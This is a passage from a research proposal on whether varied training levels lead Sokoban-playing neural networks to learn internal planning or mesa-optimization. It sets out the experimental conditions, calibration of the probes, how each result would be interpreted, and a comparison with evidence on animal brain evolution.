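| Three sets of weights, with one chosen for each level | 3× | 8 | 8 |

The copies in the third version would start from different random activations, and the network would average their outputs. The second and third versions do the same amount of computation and differ only in depth. The fourth has more parameters than the basic version but no more depth or computation. Researchers would have to clear the network's activations after every move, since otherwise a long level would give every version extra depth. Clearing them would also erase the network's memory of earlier moves, so the hidden-information condition includes a record of the squares already seen.

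Crossing all these conditions would give 128 combinations, which is a lot even for small networks. A first stage could vary only the number of levels, the need for planning and the network, which gives 32 combinations, or 512 training runs with 16 seeds each. If half the networks in a condition planned, the standard error of that share would be 12.5 percentage points with 16 seeds and about 6 with 64. It would make sense to start with 16 seeds and add more near any threshold, where Gibson's results suggest that networks trained from different seeds will differ in whether they plan.

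Researchers should choose the internal measures before they train the networks. The four proposed in the previous section are how many steps ahead a plan affects the next move, how much success depends on the plan, how much the network gains from extra computation, and how often it can pursue a substituted goal. There are so many conditions and ways to build a probe that someone who chose the measures afterwards could probably find a pattern to support either side.

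The measures also need calibrating. A network trained to copy the program of fixed rules should score close to zero, and a network with a built-in search procedure should score high. If the measures don't distinguish the two, the rest of the experiment is not worth running. One version of the network might still store its plans in a form the probes miss, so a low score should count as absence of planning only if the interventions also find no evidence of it.

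Earlier results support two further precautions. Every network should begin with partly solved levels, so that networks trained on only 1,000 levels succeed often enough early on to learn. Researchers should also measure planning throughout training, because a network might plan for a while and then memorise its levels. Comparing networks at the same success rate, as well as at the same number of training steps, would help show whether a network plans less or has just learned less.

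### What the results would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Planning increases with the number of levels, but only in levels that defeat the fixed rules | Good evidence for the link |
| Success on new levels increases, but planning does not | Diversity favours general heuristics |
| Planning is equally common with 1,000 and 900,000 levels | Something other than diversity produces it |
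| Planning increases even where fixed rules are enough | Diversity favours planning that the task doesn't need, or the measures are picking up something else |
| More runs in sequence increase planning, but extra weights do not | Serial depth is a better proxy than parameter count |
| Networks plan, but can't pursue a substituted goal | Evidence for learned planning, but not for a mesa-optimizer with a separate objective |

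The second result would weaken the argument from diversity the most, provided that the networks had room to search and the measures had passed calibration. It would mean that varied training made the networks better at the game, as the argument implies, but by some means other than planning.

The third is harder to interpret because Hubinger and colleagues make a separate argument, from compression, that even a single long maze could produce search. Planning with few levels would count against the argument from diversity but could still fit the one from compression. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a penalty on large weights, a common way to favour simpler solutions, to half of the runs. If compression is the cause, the penalty should make planning more common at every number of levels.

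There is less theory to predict the effects of irreversibility and hidden information. Planning should matter less when the player can undo a bad push, so it would be surprising if a network planned just as much with pulling allowed. Hidden squares could increase or decrease planning, because they add possibilities to consider but also make long plans less reliable, as slips did for Madani's planner. Planning might therefore peak when the visible area is of intermediate size. Two settings may be too few to find such a peak, so the second stage should include several sizes of visible area.

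A clear result in Sokoban might still depend on the grid, because a plan there can take the form of a line of activity across the board. Boxworld would be a good second test. The player still moves on a grid, but the hard part is choosing the order in which to use the keys, and that order doesn't map naturally onto positions on the board.

### Comparison with evidence from animals

Nobody can run an experiment like this on species. Heesom-Green and colleagues cite studies of frogs, marsupials and some primates that found smaller brains in more seasonal habitats. They also cite Fristoe and colleagues, who found that large brains in birds were as likely to evolve in stable habitats as in changing ones. Seasonal and stable habitats differ in food, temperature and predators, so it is hard to say which of these mattered. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since Fristoe and colleagues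 concluded that large brains helped birds colonise variable habitats.

Shared ancestry also complicates comparisons between species. Statistical methods can account for it, but they can't show what an ancestor's habitat was like or how that ancestor would have evolved in a different one. With neural networks, researchers can start from the same weights, change one thing about the training and repeat the whole training run 64 times.

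Researchers would learn about gradient descent from these experiments. If diverse levels produced planning in Sokoban networks, that would show that diversity can be enough, but not that it caused planning in our ancestors, who also needed food and had rivals. A negative result would not settle the question for animals either. Natural selection worked through the genome, a bottleneck that may have favoured search and that gradient descent lacks. Even Heesom-Green's evolved networks lack it, because their offspring inherit a full list of connections and starting weights.

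Researchers could add a bottleneck by training a small set of numbers, perhaps 10,000, from which a fixed procedure generates all the weights of a much larger network. If these networks planned more often than ordinary ones with the same levels, depth and computation, that would suggest the genome's small size helped produce planning. It would also mean that experiments with ordinary networks underestimate how strongly a varied environment pushed animals towards planning.
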